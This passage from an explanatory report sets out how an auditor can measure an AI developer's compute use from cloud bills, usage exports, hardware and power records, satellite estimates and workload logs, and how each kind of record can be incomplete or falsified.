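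An earlier rule, ASU 2023-07, is already in force and may lead to more disclosure of compute spending. It requires a public company to disclose, for each part of the business, the significant expenses that it regularly reports to its chief decision maker. The rule has no fixed list of expense categories, so a developer whose chief executive regularly receives a figure for compute spending would have to publish it if it is significant, though only in dollars.

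## Invoices, contracts and cloud billing data

Most contracts and billing records state quantities as well as amounts of money, so an auditor usually doesn't have to guess the price of an accelerator-hour. In a hypothetical example of how the documents fit together, a developer rents 8,000 H100 chips from a cloud provider for a year, starting on 1 January, at $2.20 per chip per hour.

### From the contract to the hourly record

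Large customers typically sign a master agreement that governs all their later purchases and covers terms such as payment dates, confidentiality and how to settle disputes. It rarely specifies a number of chips, so it proves little about compute. An auditor should still read it, because its confidentiality clause may stop the developer from sharing other documents and it may name subsidiaries that can place their own orders.

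The order form covers one purchase and gives the chip type, number, location, start date, duration and price. In this example, the order is for 8,000 chips for 8,760 hours at a total price of $154 million, so it could supply at most 70.1 million accelerator-hours unless the parties amended it. The form doesn't prove delivery, since the provider may, for example, have installed half of the chips three months late.

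An order can contain a capacity reservation and a spending commitment, which are easy to confuse. In a reservation, the provider holds particular machines for the customer. In a spending commitment, the customer promises to spend, say, $150 million over a year in return for lower prices. An auditor can calculate accelerator-hours from a reservation but not from a spending commitment, because the customer could meet the commitment by buying storage or ordinary processors.

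The monthly invoice shows the amount owed, the billing period, and usually the amount for each service. A January invoice for the 8,000 chips would show 5.95 million accelerator-hours (744 hours per chip) and $13.1 million. Some cloud invoices give only one amount per service, in which case the auditor has to get the hours from the usage export.

A usage export is a data file that lists the items behind the invoice. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), lets customers break down their usage by hour and by individual resource, according to its introduction to the current format. Providers often rent H100s in machines of eight, so the invented developer would have 1,000 machines, and an hourly export for January would contain about 744,000 lines.

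### The fields of a usage line

Each cloud provider used to have its own names for the columns in these files. FOCUS (2026), the FinOps Open Cost and Usage Specification, gives the columns common names and definitions. (FinOps is the practice of managing cloud spending.) The table shows the fields that matter most to a compute audit, with invented values for one machine over one hour.

| Field | Example | What an auditor can learn from it |
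|---|---|---|
| Billing account and sub-account | Main account, "research-2" | Who pays, and which account holds the machine |
| Resource and product type | One machine with eight H100s | Chip type and number of chips |
| Region | Eastern United States | Where the machine is |
| Start and end of the charge period | 14 January, 09:00 to 10:00 | When the usage took place |
| Consumed quantity and unit | 1 machine-hour | The amount, here eight accelerator-hours |
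| List cost | $28.00 | The cost at public prices |
| Contracted cost | $17.60 | The cost at the negotiated price |
| Reservation status | Used | Whether the reserved capacity was in use |
| Tags | "project: evaluations" | The customer's own label |

Most mistakes with these files come from reading the wrong column. In Microsoft's example, a customer uses 24 hours of a service priced in blocks of 100 hours. The consumed quantity is 24 and the priced quantity is 0.24. A third column, which adjusts for machine size, shows 6 "normalized hours". An auditor who took the priced quantity for hours would understate the usage by a factor of 100. In the invented case, counting machine-hours as accelerator-hours would understate it by a factor of eight.

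An auditor can misread the cost columns when a customer pays in advance. If the developer paid the whole $154 million in January, the billed cost would all appear in that month, while the effective cost would be spread over the year. The export may also contain both the advance payment and the hourly charges that use it up, so an auditor who included both when adding up list or contracted costs could count the same money twice. Microsoft marks advance payments in its export so that customers can leave them out of those totals.

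The billing period is the period the invoice covers, and the charge period is when the usage happened. A correction to December's usage can appear on a later invoice, so the auditor should select lines by charge period. Some summaries also lose detail with age. According to AWS's *Column Definitions*, one of its standard summary views replaces any usage date more than three months old with the first day of the month. An auditor using that view in May could still total December's usage, but couldn't tell whether a training run began on the 3rd or the 20th. FOCUS also provides for information on how complete a file is and when the provider last updated it, which matters if the developer exported December's data on 2 January.

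Another set of fields identifies which company sells the service, which hosts it and which sends the invoice. These can be three different companies. If a small cloud provider rents chips from a larger one and then rents them to the developer, an auditor with records from both providers might count the same chips twice.

### Reserved hours and used hours

A customer with a reservation pays whether or not it runs the machines. If the invented developer ran its machines for only 4.7 million of the 5.95 million accelerator-hours it reserved for January, its invoice would still be $13.1 million. At 50% utilisation, the reserved hours could provide 1.06 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the European threshold, but the hours actually used could provide only 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

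Recent billing formats distinguish used from unused reserved capacity. FOCUS's *Capacity Reservation Status* defines a column that marks each charge against a reservation as used or unused, and providers that offer reservations must include it to comply with the standard. AWS added a similar column to the format described in its *Cost and Usage Report (CUR) 2.0*. Nebius, a cloud provider that specialises in AI, offers an hourly export that separates used from unused consumption for individual machines, according to its *FinOps efficiency for AI workloads with FOCUS-compliant billing data*. However, Microsoft left the reservation columns empty when it introduced its FOCUS 1.2 export, and an auditor could easily mistake those blanks for a sign that the customer had no reservations.

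The distinction helps the auditor test a developer's claim that it carried out no large undeclared run. If the provider recorded 1.25 million hours as unused, the auditor can subtract them from the hours available for a hidden run, because no machine was running on that capacity. This depends on the provider's record being accurate, so the auditor should confirm the status of large unused blocks before subtracting them.

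However, "used" here means only that the customer had started a machine, which may have spent the hour waiting for data or doing nothing. The same is true of capacity rented by the hour without a reservation. The provider charges for the time between starting the machine and stopping it, so a customer who forgets to stop one over a weekend pays for the weekend.

### What billing records can and can't prove

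Billing records are good evidence of the number and type of chips a customer paid for, how long it paid for them, and which account paid. A provider normally earns more by overstating the hours, and the customer saves money by noticing, so a developer that pays a $13.1 million invoice without complaint probably received roughly the capacity billed. This inference is weaker when the provider has invested in the developer or gives it free credits, because neither party may care much about the exact number of hours.

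The records contain almost nothing about what the chips did. They don't give utilisation or identify the model. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue that providers could probably distinguish training from inference and estimate the compute a job consumed by combining billing information with basic technical data about how customers use the hardware. They think more detailed facts, such as which data a developer trained on, would require access to the customer's code and data. An auditor with only the bill lacks even the basic technical data that the provider has.

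A developer can tag each machine with a project or a model, but an auditor can't rely on these tags alone to fill this gap, because the developer writes them. If an engineer tags a machine "safety research" and then trains a product on it, the provider's export will still show "safety research". A tag is therefore a statement by the developer, even in a file that comes straight from the provider, and the auditor would need job-level records to check it.

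### Four ways to receive the same record

An auditor can receive records of the same month of compute use in four forms, which differ more in who could have altered or withheld information than in what they contain.

| Form | Detail | Main weakness | Useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDF invoice from the developer | Monthly totals | The developer could edit it or leave some invoices out | Compare it with the payment on the bank statement |
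| Data export from the developer | Hourly lines | The developer could filter or edit it | Compare it with the invoice and the provider's console |
| Read-only access to the billing console | Whatever the auditor's permissions allow | The developer decides which accounts the auditor can see | Compare the visible accounts with contracts and payments |
| Data sent by the provider | Depends on the request | The provider could omit accounts or make mistakes | Check which legal entities and accounts the request covered |

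The PCAOB's paragraph .10A covers electronic information from outside the company, including the PDFs and exports that the developer passes on. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order approving the rule, commenters worried that auditors would have to test every outside document. The PCAOB's *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025) therefore allows auditors to skip separate testing if there is at most a remote possibility that someone modified the information enough to make it unreliable.

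The exception suits small, routine expenses. In the PCAOB's *Examples of Evaluating the Reliability of External Information* (2025), it applies to PDF invoices from many suppliers, none related to the company, where each invoice is a small part of the total and the auditor has judged the risk to be low. A large developer's compute invoices don't meet most of these conditions. A few suppliers send most of them, some of those suppliers may own shares in the developer, and one invoice can cover enough compute for a run above a legal threshold. An auditor measuring a developer's compute use should therefore test the PDFs.

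The guidance's closest example to a data export is a company that receives a daily feed of customers' payments from its bank and converts it for its own accounting system. Because the company converts the data, the auditor must do some testing, such as comparing a selection of payments with bank statements the auditor has already found reliable. A compute auditor could likewise compare lines in the export with the provider's console.

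Comparing the export's total cost with the invoice is also worthwhile, but it doesn't verify the hours. Someone could halve the hours on every line and double the hourly price without changing the total. The auditor also has to check the hours against an invoice that lists them, or the hourly price against the negotiated price in the order form.

A file can also be incomplete without anyone having altered it. AWS (2023) lets customers choose the columns and filter the rows before it delivers an export. If the developer filters out an account, a test for later modification won't detect the omission, because the file is exactly as AWS delivered it. AWS suggests filters for ordinary uses such as giving each business unit its own costs, and its sample query selects only the line's identifier, time interval, usage amount, location and cost. An auditor who received that file couldn't tell which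 account used the machines or what kind of machines they were. The auditor should therefore ask for the query that produced the file, and preferably watch someone run it again without filters.

Choosing which columns to share can also make access easier to negotiate. A developer that considers its prices secret could remove the cost columns and still show the auditor every accelerator-hour. The auditor could not then match the file to the invoices, so one compromise is to let the auditor inspect the full file on the developer's premises and take away only the version without prices.

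With read-only access to the console, the auditor can view and download the provider's figures without the developer handling the file. This makes the evidence more reliable under the PCAOB's ranking. But a developer with two billing accounts could give access to one and not mention the other, leaving the auditor with genuine but incomplete records. Data sent by the provider avoids the developer's systems, but the auditor still has to know which providers to ask.

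### Sampling invoices

A computer can add up 744,000 lines of a usage export in seconds, so an auditor can total the whole export and use sampling only for checks that take a person's time. For each sampled invoice, the auditor would compare the price and chip type with the order form, the hours with the usage export, the amount with the bank payment, and the date and account code with the ledger.

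Under the PCAOB's *AS 2315*, auditors can examine the most important items individually and sample the rest, so that every remaining item has a chance of being selected. They then project the errors in the sample to all the remaining items. Suppose a developer has 2,490 invoices from technology suppliers, of which 90 are for more than $1 million. The auditor examines all 90 and a random 120 of the other 2,400, or one in twenty. If those 120 invoices include 40,000 accelerator-hours that the developer left out of its reported total, the projected omission is 800,000 hours. If the tolerance is 1 million hours, the auditor should test more invoices, because the projection is close to that limit and the true figure could easily be higher than projected.

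Random samples work well for finding errors scattered across many invoices, but they can easily miss something a developer has hidden in a few. If the developer paid the $11 million for a run at the European threshold through 12 invoices of about $930,000 each, all of them would fall below the $1 million limit, and a random sample of one invoice in twenty would miss all 12 about 54% of the time. Examining every invoice from companies that sell cloud services, chips or data-centre space, whatever the amount, would work better here. The PCAOB allows auditors to select items by a characteristic like this, but they can't project the results to the invoices they didn't examine.

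If the developer can't produce an invoice that the auditor has selected, the auditor should ask whether the conclusion would change if the missing invoice were wrong. A missing $900 invoice for software would hardly matter, but a missing $900,000 invoice from a cloud provider might. If the conclusion would change, the auditor has to find other evidence and consider whether the reason for the gap casts doubt on management's honesty.

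### Finding invoices that aren't on the list

Checking every invoice on the developer's list won't reveal any that the developer left off. To find unrecorded purchases, the PCAOB suggests looking at payments made after the end of the period.

In a compute audit, the auditor would check payments from January to March for any that relate to usage in December or earlier. The search has to cover at least as long as suppliers give customers to pay. It would catch an invoice that arrived late or that someone held back, but not capacity the developer had paid for in advance.

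An auditor can also start from the supplier master list, the file of every supplier that a company has set up for payment. They can search it for companies that might sell compute, then ask for each one's contract and invoices. The auditor should also look up any unfamiliar supplier that received large payments, since a reseller's name may not show that it sells compute. The list won't include suppliers that a subsidiary pays from its own system.

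Bank records include payments that never went through the normal purchasing system. The auditor should get statements for every account directly from the banks and trace all large payments to a known purpose. This is probably the strongest test for missing invoices, because a developer has much less control over a bank's records than over its own list of suppliers. It misses compute that the developer didn't pay for in cash.

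Open Exam Prep's *Audit Sampling Risk and Sample Design*, a study guide for auditors, also lists suppliers' statements, open purchase orders and records of deliveries that the company hasn't yet matched to an invoice. For cloud capacity, the equivalent of a delivery record might be an email from the provider saying that a cluster is ready. If the email is dated 1 October and the first invoice covers December, the auditor should ask who used the cluster in October and November, and who paid for it.

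An auditor can also check whether billing data is complete by comparing it with the invoices. A provider issues invoices to a billing account, which can have many sub-accounts. If a developer leaves a sub-account out of its export, the lines will add up to less than the invoice. Version 1.4 of FOCUS should make this comparison easier, because it adds a dataset of invoice details that customers can match to the usage lines. The project ratified it on 4 June 2026, but providers still had to add the new fields to their exports, as cloudmagazin (2026) reported that month. The comparison can't reveal a whole billing account that the developer withheld, because the invoices for that account would be missing too. To find one, the auditor has to rely on payments or on the provider.

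### Can anyone check the meter?

All these tests compare one record with another, and most of the records come from the provider's own meter. A customer that rents whole machines can partly check the meter by recording when it started and stopped each one. The check is much harder when a customer pays for a model's answers by the token, because the customer may not see the model's hidden reasoning tokens or know whether the provider reused earlier work that should have cost less. This matters to a compute audit when a developer buys another company's model outputs as training data.

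In *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (November 2026), Du, Feng and colleagues propose a way to make token bills verifiable. They consider AI agents that make many model calls through a broker, which chooses the provider for each call. The broker could charge for an expensive model but use a cheap one, or count one genuine receipt twice and omit another. An auditor who checked each receipt separately and added up the charges could accept that bill.

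Their system, TokenProv, works in four steps:

1. The user signs an authorisation that sets the permitted models, the prices and a spending limit.
2. Whenever the agent's software passes a call to the broker, or the broker passes it to a provider, both sides sign a record of the handover and keep a copy.
3. The provider signs a receipt with the token counts and the charge, tied to that particular call.
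4. An auditor checks that every call a provider accepted has exactly one receipt, recalculates each charge, and compares the total with the bill.

If the broker leaves a call out of the bill, the provider can show the auditor its signed copy of the handover. A signed receipt doesn't prove that the provider counted the tokens correctly, so TokenProv also requires evidence about the count. The provider can either meter the tokens in a protected part of its hardware that signs a record of the process, or supply a cryptographic proof. If it uses a cryptographic proof, the receipt fixes the underlying data in advance, and the provider has to produce the proof only if an auditor asks.

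Du and colleagues tested the system on five fairly small models, with 1.7 billion to 14 billion parameters. Throughput was 94.4% to 107.4% of its level without the system, so the slowdown was too small to distinguish from normal variation between runs. Delaying the proofs until the audit cut the time they added to an eight-call request from 1.2 seconds to under 9 milliseconds.

In 100 simulated attacks, an adversary could sign false records and adjust its method after each failure. TokenProv rejected all 1,600 attempts. A simple log of signed records accepted the first attempt in every attack, but a log that also matched handovers to receipts rejected all 1,600. Most of the protection in this test therefore seems to have come from matching records, as an auditor does when reconciling invoices with usage, rather than from the more advanced cryptography.

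The experiments provide less evidence about the meter itself. Du and colleagues timed proofs that the charges were calculated correctly and linked to the right request, but not proofs of the model's whole computation. Their hardware test covered the signing of receipts, while the token accounting ran on an ordinary computer. A provider could therefore have miscounted tokens before the protected step and still passed these tests, although the full design is meant to prevent this.

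Collusion is a more serious problem for compute audits. When the broker and the provider colluded to deceive the user, the auditor rejected all 500 attempts because a signed record from the agent's software contradicted them. When the agent's software also colluded and all three submitted a consistent false history, the auditor accepted all 500. TokenProv assumes that the user is honest and wants an accurate bill, but in a compute audit the user is the developer being audited, which may want to understate its use. If the provider agreed to help, the two could sign matching records of 3 million accelerator-hours for a job that took 6 million, and the signatures would all be valid.

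## Purchase, lease and power records for chips a developer controls

A developer that trains a model on its own chips isn't billed for the hours they run. It paid for the chips once, and their depreciation usually doesn't depend on how much they are used. Electricity is the main cost that rises with use. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers cloud billing data usable for monitoring today, but these data don't cover chips on a company's own premises. An auditor therefore has to calculate the most computation the chips could have done, then look for evidence of how much they did.

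### Google's TPUs and Colossus 2

Google runs its TPU chips in its own data centres. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) estimates that one site in Nebraska has the computing capacity of 199,000 H100s. Google owns the chips there, and Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind, the group's AI laboratory, only as a "speculative" user. If DeepMind trained a model at the site, no outside supplier would issue an invoice for the computing time. Google's purchase records could show how many chips the group has, but Google also uses TPUs for its other products and rents them to customers. The group's total is therefore only an upper limit on DeepMind's compute, and is probably well above the actual amount.

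Colossus 2, in Memphis, shows how one site can leave several kinds of record. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI and now part of SpaceX, owns the chips. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) names Anthropic, the coding company Cursor and SpaceXAI itself as users, and estimates the site's capacity at 1.1 million H100-equivalents. In November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* listed the site second, at 946 megawatts (MW).

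Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity at the Colossus sites, according to Futurum Group's *SpaceX S-1*. That agreement should leave a contract, invoices and bank payments in both companies' records. *xAI's Colossus Cluster*, from the newsletter measuredai, reports that Cursor's agreement exchanged compute for data and intellectual property instead of cash, so an auditor searching for payments could miss it. SpaceX announced in June 2026 that it would buy Cursor, which would make any charge between them internal. SpaceXAI's own training runs need no contract or payment.

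An auditor could measure SpaceXAI's compute by starting from the capacity of all its sites and subtracting what it supplied to others. SpaceX's capital spending is a poor starting point because such spending normally includes buildings and power equipment. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes that servers and networks make up about two thirds of a data centre's cost. Futurum Group reports that SpaceX spent $7.72 billion on AI infrastructure in the first three months of 2026, but some of the chips may not have started running until a later quarter.

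### The documents that replace the cloud bill

| Document | What it shows | What can mislead an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase order | Chip type, number, price and promised delivery | Later changes and cancellations |
| Supplier invoice | Chips billed and the amount owed | Advance payment for chips that haven't arrived |
| Shipping and receiving records | When and where the chips arrived | Onward shipment to another site |
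| Serial-number inventory | Which machines the developer has, and in which racks | Out-of-date or copied lists |
| Fixed-asset register | Cost, date put into service, depreciation and disposal | One line for thousands of chips, or fully depreciated chips that still run |
| Data-centre lease | Location, space and the power the landlord must supply | Space that the developer sublets or hasn't filled |
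| Electricity bill | Energy used at a site in each billing period | Other tenants or equipment on the same meter |

Suppose a developer orders 2,500 servers with eight H100s each in February. The supplier invoices the developer in April, the servers arrive in June, and the accountants record them as in service from 1 August. These records all cover the same 20,000 chips, but an auditor has to decide which date to start counting their hours from. If engineers ran the cluster throughout July, counting from August would leave out 14.9 million accelerator-hours, enough at 50% utilisation for two runs at the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. An auditor looking for an undeclared run should count from the day the servers first had power.

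The end date needs the same care, because a developer could record working servers as sold or scrapped and keep running them. The auditor should ask for a record of the buyer's payment or the recycler's receipt.

The auditor can check whether recorded chips exist by picking serial numbers from the inventory register and finding the machines. Picking machines in the data centre and looking them up in the register can reveal chips the developer didn't record, but only in rooms the auditor can enter.

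A few mismatched serial numbers are normal because operators replace faulty chips. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, cite a study of 1,056 chips at an American supercomputing centre, where operators replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, a developer with 20,000 chips would replace about 90 a year, so repairs would be unlikely to explain 900 mismatches in that time.

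### From a ceiling to an estimate

Once the auditor knows how many chips the developer had, they can calculate the most computation the chips could have done by multiplying that number by the hours in service and the peak speed per chip. There are 3,672 hours from 1 August to 31 December, so the 20,000 chips could supply at most 73.4 million accelerator-hours, or 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP at the H100's 16-bit peak. This ceiling doesn't depend on the developer's claims about how it used the chips.

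Metered power can lower this figure. Suppose the site's electricity bills for the five months total 90,000 megawatt-hours (MWh), and measurements show that the whole site uses 1.25 times as much energy as its computing equipment, mostly because of cooling. The computing equipment then used 72,000 MWh. The auditor also measures the cluster's draw, including its share of the network, as 1.4 kilowatts per chip in training and 0.4 when idle. (All these figures are invented.)

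If the developer switched its machines off whenever they had no work, 72,000 MWh would cover 51.4 million chip-hours of training. If it left them on, their idle consumption alone would have been 29,376 MWh over the whole period. Training adds one kilowatt-hour per chip-hour to that, so the remaining 42,624 MWh corresponds to 42.6 million chip-hours.

| Assumption | Accelerator-hours of work | FLOP at peak speed | FLOP at 50% utilisation |
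|---|---|---|---|
| Every chip worked throughout | 73.4 million | 2.6 × 10^26 | 1.3 × 10^26 |
| Power bill, idle machines off | 51.4 million | 1.8 × 10^26 | 9.2 × 10^25 |
| Power bill, idle machines on | 42.6 million | 1.5 × 10^26 | 7.6 × 10^25 |

The auditor needed the power bill to rule out a run of 10^26 FLOP, the figure in the American state laws. Based on the bill, the cluster would have fallen just short of that figure at 50% utilisation, even if idle machines were off. This holds only for 16-bit training, because the cluster could have exceeded 10^26 FLOP at the same utilisation with 8-bit numbers.

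The estimate depends on the measurements as much as on the bill. If the developer overstated how much energy it used for cooling and the auditor divided by 1.4 instead of 1.25, the estimate with idle machines off would fall from 51.4 million hours to 45.9 million. Limiting the chips' power during training would also make the estimate too low, because each hour of work would use less energy than the auditor assumed. An auditor should measure a cluster while it runs a known job, and check whether its power settings were the same earlier in the year.

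Some sites have no utility bill to check. Colossus 2 had no utility power when Cleanview, a market-data company, described it in 2026. SpaceXAI had installed gas turbines across the state border in Mississippi, so an auditor would need fuel invoices and generator readings instead.

Ansari notes that power records can't by themselves distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling, and that no published study has measured how often power monitoring misclassifies other work as training. At an AI developer, running models for customers would be similarly hard to tell apart from training.

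At a very large site, even an accurate electricity bill may be too coarse to reveal a run of 10^25 FLOP. All of Colossus 2, at 50% utilisation, could complete one in about five hours. A 1% error in a year's energy use at full load would equal 88 hours of operation, enough for 17 such runs.

### DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million

DeepSeek published its well-known cost figure for V3 without the records needed to check it. The model's technical report, from December 2024, gave 2.788 million H800-hours for training. DeepSeek multiplied those hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per hour to estimate what they would have cost on the rental market, and got $5.576 million. The estimate would have been $4.2 million at $1.50 per hour and $8.4 million at $3.

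The hours themselves are plausible given DeepSeek's other figures. V3 uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and DeepSeek reported 14.8 trillion tokens of training data, so the formula 6 × P × D gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek attributed 2.664 million of the hours to pre-training, which implies utilisation of about 35% of the H800's 16-bit peak. All of these inputs come from DeepSeek, so the calculation shows only that its figures are consistent with one another.

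DeepSeek reported a cluster of 2,048 chips, which would have had to run continuously for 57 days. An auditor would look for records of the purchase or lease of those chips and of the electricity they used, which would be about 3,900 MWh if each chip drew 1.4 kilowatts. DeepSeek's technical report included neither record.

Outsiders mostly disputed what the $5.6 million represented. In January 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind it, had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation and had spent well over $500 million on hardware. DeepSeek's report had excluded earlier research and experiments from the $5.6 million. Both figures could be right, because 50,000 chips can supply 438 million chip-hours a year and V3's training would have taken 0.6% of that. SemiAnalysis didn't publish purchase records for its estimate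 either.

DeepSeek has since published more figures like these. In March 2025 it reported that serving its V3 and R1 models had used an average of about 1,800 H800s over one day, again priced at $2 an hour. In a *Nature* paper on R1 that September, it reported that the training that turned V3's base model into R1 took 147,000 H800-hours and cost $294,000. In supplementary material, it also acknowledged owning A100s, an older Nvidia chip, and using them for preparatory work. These disclosures account for more of its chip time, but they include no asset register or power bills that an outsider could use to check the hours.

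### Forged papers and dummy servers

Purchase and shipping records are relatively cheap to inspect and reveal little about how a model works, but a determined company can falsify them. Avellar and Grunewald rated ways to check whether exported AI chips are where their owners claim. One is to trace a random sample of chips through contracts, transport documents and the receiving site's records. They rated this "low" for effectiveness, meaning that an adversary with moderate resources could defeat it alone. They rated on-site inspection "high" and remote video inspection "medium", partly because AI can now produce a convincing fake video feed. They based these ratings on judgement and didn't test any of the methods.

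A criminal case in New York shows why inspectors need to do more than count machines and read labels. In March 2026, federal prosecutors charged three men connected with the server manufacturer Super Micro, including a co-founder, with conspiring to send restricted AI servers to China. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York (*Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*), a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers and claimed to be their final user, though many went on to China. Prosecutors allege that the defendants staged thousands of non-working replicas for inspection where the company was supposedly storing the real servers. Some of the replicas allegedly appeared at an audit by the manufacturer in August 2025 and again at a government inspection, with serial-number labels that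 the men had moved using a hair dryer.

One defendant, a contractor, pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026 (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). The co-founder has pleaded not guilty, and the third man has not appeared in court (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Super Micro is not a defendant and has said that its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme.

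If the allegations are true, the sales were real, and an auditor who compared the orders, invoices and payments might have found nothing wrong. The false information would have been about who would use the servers and where they were. A developer could hide a training run the same way, by leaving replicas at a declared site while the real servers ran somewhere else. The auditor would then count a large number of idle chips at the declared site and never look for the second site.

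Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the identity of the company's representatives, look for tampered labels, and test whether the equipment works. Because serial numbers can be forged, they suggest using them for a first check and then verifying the identity of switched-on chips cryptographically. Power readings would also expose replicas in a data centre, since 1,000 idle eight-chip servers would draw about 3.2 MW on the figures used above and replicas would draw nothing. Power readings wouldn't help in a warehouse, where real servers are off too.

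Another option is to pick a few serial numbers at random and require the owner to deliver those chips to an inspector within 24 to 48 hours. Avellar and Grunewald also rated this "high". This check proves that the selected chips are nearby, but it can't find chips missing from the list.

### What outsiders can estimate

Satellite images and public permits give an auditor information that doesn't come from the developer's accounts. Epoch AI counts the cooling units and their fans on and around a data centre and estimates how much heat they can remove. From this it calculates the power available to the computing equipment. It then infers the likely type of chip from estimates of which companies own which chips, assuming about three months between sale and installation. To estimate the number of chips, it divides the site's power by the power each chip needs.

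At one building in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit document listed a water flow equivalent to about 212 MW. The match is encouraging, but Epoch AI had adjusted its model using reference data, and the comparison tests only the cooling estimate. Estimating the number of chips also depends on identifying the right type of chip. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the cooling model gave an unrealistic 1.5 GW for one building because the researchers had mistaken one type of cooling equipment for another.

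Epoch AI believes its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For Colossus 2, that is a range of about 680 to 1,320 MW. Epoch AI also revises its figures as evidence arrives. On 6 November 2026, it reduced its count of the main chip type at a Huawei site from 118,000 to 104,700, according to its *AI data centers updates*. The Federation of American Scientists notes in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* that the published method doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the images, so another team might reach a different figure from the same ones.

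These estimates are still accurate enough to reveal a large discrepancy. If a developer's register lists 20,000 H100s at a site, the computing equipment should need about 28 MW. An outside estimate of 35 MW wouldn't be unusual, but if the estimate were 80 MW, the auditor would have good reason to ask what else is in the building. It might be another tenant, or equipment for chips that haven't arrived.

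Satellite images can also reveal a site that appears nowhere in the developer's records. However, Epoch AI estimated in December 2026 that its database covered only 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a likely range of 30 to 79%. Sites below 100 MW are harder to find. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, a site with 100 MW for computing could run about 71,000 H100s, enough at 50% utilisation for more than 100 runs of 10^25 FLOP in a year. Even when Epoch AI's researchers find a site, they often can't tell who is using it, because developers and data-centre owners tend to keep their rental agreements secret.

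## Workload logs and disclosures of how compute was divided

Suppose an auditor has established that a developer paid for 100 million H100-hours in a quarter and that the chips were running for most of that time. The auditor still doesn't know which jobs used the hours, how fast the chips worked, or what the jobs were for. The accounts separate research expense from cost of revenue but don't list individual jobs. Engineers record this information mostly to share scarce chips and find faults, so an auditor has to adapt their records to a different purpose.

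### The records engineers keep

On a large cluster, engineers usually submit jobs to a scheduler, a program that keeps a queue and assigns each job to free chips. The scheduler records who submitted the job, how many chips it received, when it started and stopped, and whether it finished. An auditor can use this log to calculate that a job that held 4,096 chips for 21 days used 2.06 million accelerator-hours. The log omits anything an engineer started by connecting to a machine directly. It can also contain little detail about services that run for months, such as a model answering customers, because each may appear as one long job.

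Managers keep separate records of how many chips each team may use. Allocations can be contentious. Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* reports that the prominent researcher Noam Shazeer told one of his teams at Google that the company had cut the team's allocation in favour of another project, and that he left for OpenAI soon afterward. An allocation record shows what managers intended a team to use, and actual use can differ. If a safety team has an allocation of 5,000 chips but uses 3,000 and lends out the rest, a disclosure based on allocations overstates the compute it used by two thirds.

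A training program also writes a log, which usually records the step number, the time each step took, and how well the model is predicting its training data. An auditor can use this log to check the amount of training data (D in the formula 6 × P × D), which they would otherwise have to take on trust. For example, 937,500 steps at 16 million tokens per step make 15 trillion tokens.

Monitoring software collects readings from the chips, including power, temperature and "GPU utilisation". On Nvidia chips, the standard utilisation figure is the percentage of time the chip was running any program, so a chip can show 100% while achieving 35% of its peak speed. An auditor who put 100% into the formula for FLOP would then get almost three times the true amount.

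| Record | What it shows | What it leaves out | Who can usually change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduler log | Account, chips and duration of each job | Work started outside the scheduler | Cluster administrators |
| Allocation record | Chips that managers assigned to each team | What the team actually used | Managers and planners |
| Training log | Steps, data and speed of one run | Every other run | The engineers running the job |
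| Chip readings | Activity, power and temperature | Who ran the job, and why | Infrastructure staff |

Some workload logs are soon deleted. Kubernetes, a common system for running software across many machines, deletes its event records after one hour by default, though they can be copied elsewhere first. An auditor who arrives in February to check the previous year may find only monthly summaries, so the developer and the auditor should agree before the audit period begins which logs to keep.

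### Making a log hard to rewrite

These records are weaker evidence than a bank's reply or a provider's bill because the developer writes all of them. An administrator with write access to the scheduler's database could change 2.06 million hours to 1.06 million with one command. Companies can reduce this risk by preventing the people who run jobs from editing the log and by recording every edit separately. These controls help against a dishonest engineer, but not if the company's managers want the record changed.

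Cryptography can reveal later changes to a log. A hash is a short code calculated from a piece of data, and changing even one digit of the data produces a completely different code. In a hash chain, each log entry contains the hash of the previous one, so if someone alters entry 500, its hash no longer matches the copy in entry 501.

A developer that controls the whole chain could recalculate every later hash and hide the change. To prevent this, the developer would send the latest hash to the auditor every day. The hash is typically 64 characters long and reveals nothing about the jobs. If the developer later produces a log that leads to a different hash for any of those days, the auditor knows that somebody changed the log.

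A related structure, the Merkle tree, combines hashes in pairs until only one remains. The developer can prove that an entry was in a log of a million entries by showing the auditor that entry and about 20 hashes. The auditor could therefore sample jobs without seeing the other entries.

These methods protect the log only after the auditor receives the hash. They would stop a developer from relabelling its jobs after learning which ones the auditor had selected, but they would not reveal labels that were false from the start or jobs that were never logged.

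### Operations a model needs and operations the chips performed

Even when logs haven't been falsified, one correct count of a run's compute can be 50% higher than another. Suppose a developer declares a run of 10^25 FLOP, based on a dense model with 111 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of data. The scheduler log shows that the run used 8.4 million H100-hours. The engineers measured the chips running at 50% of peak speed, which gives a total of 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. An auditor might suspect that the declaration omits 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

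Recomputation can explain most of the difference. If the engineers used it to save memory, the chips had to process the text twice, which raises the number of operations per parameter and token from the usual six to eight, and the total from 10^25 to 1.33 × 10^25 FLOP.

The rest could come from faults. When a chip fails, engineers restart the run from the last saved copy of the model and repeat the steps since then. If they had to repeat one step for every eight that counted, the total would rise by another 12.5%, to 1.5 × 10^25.

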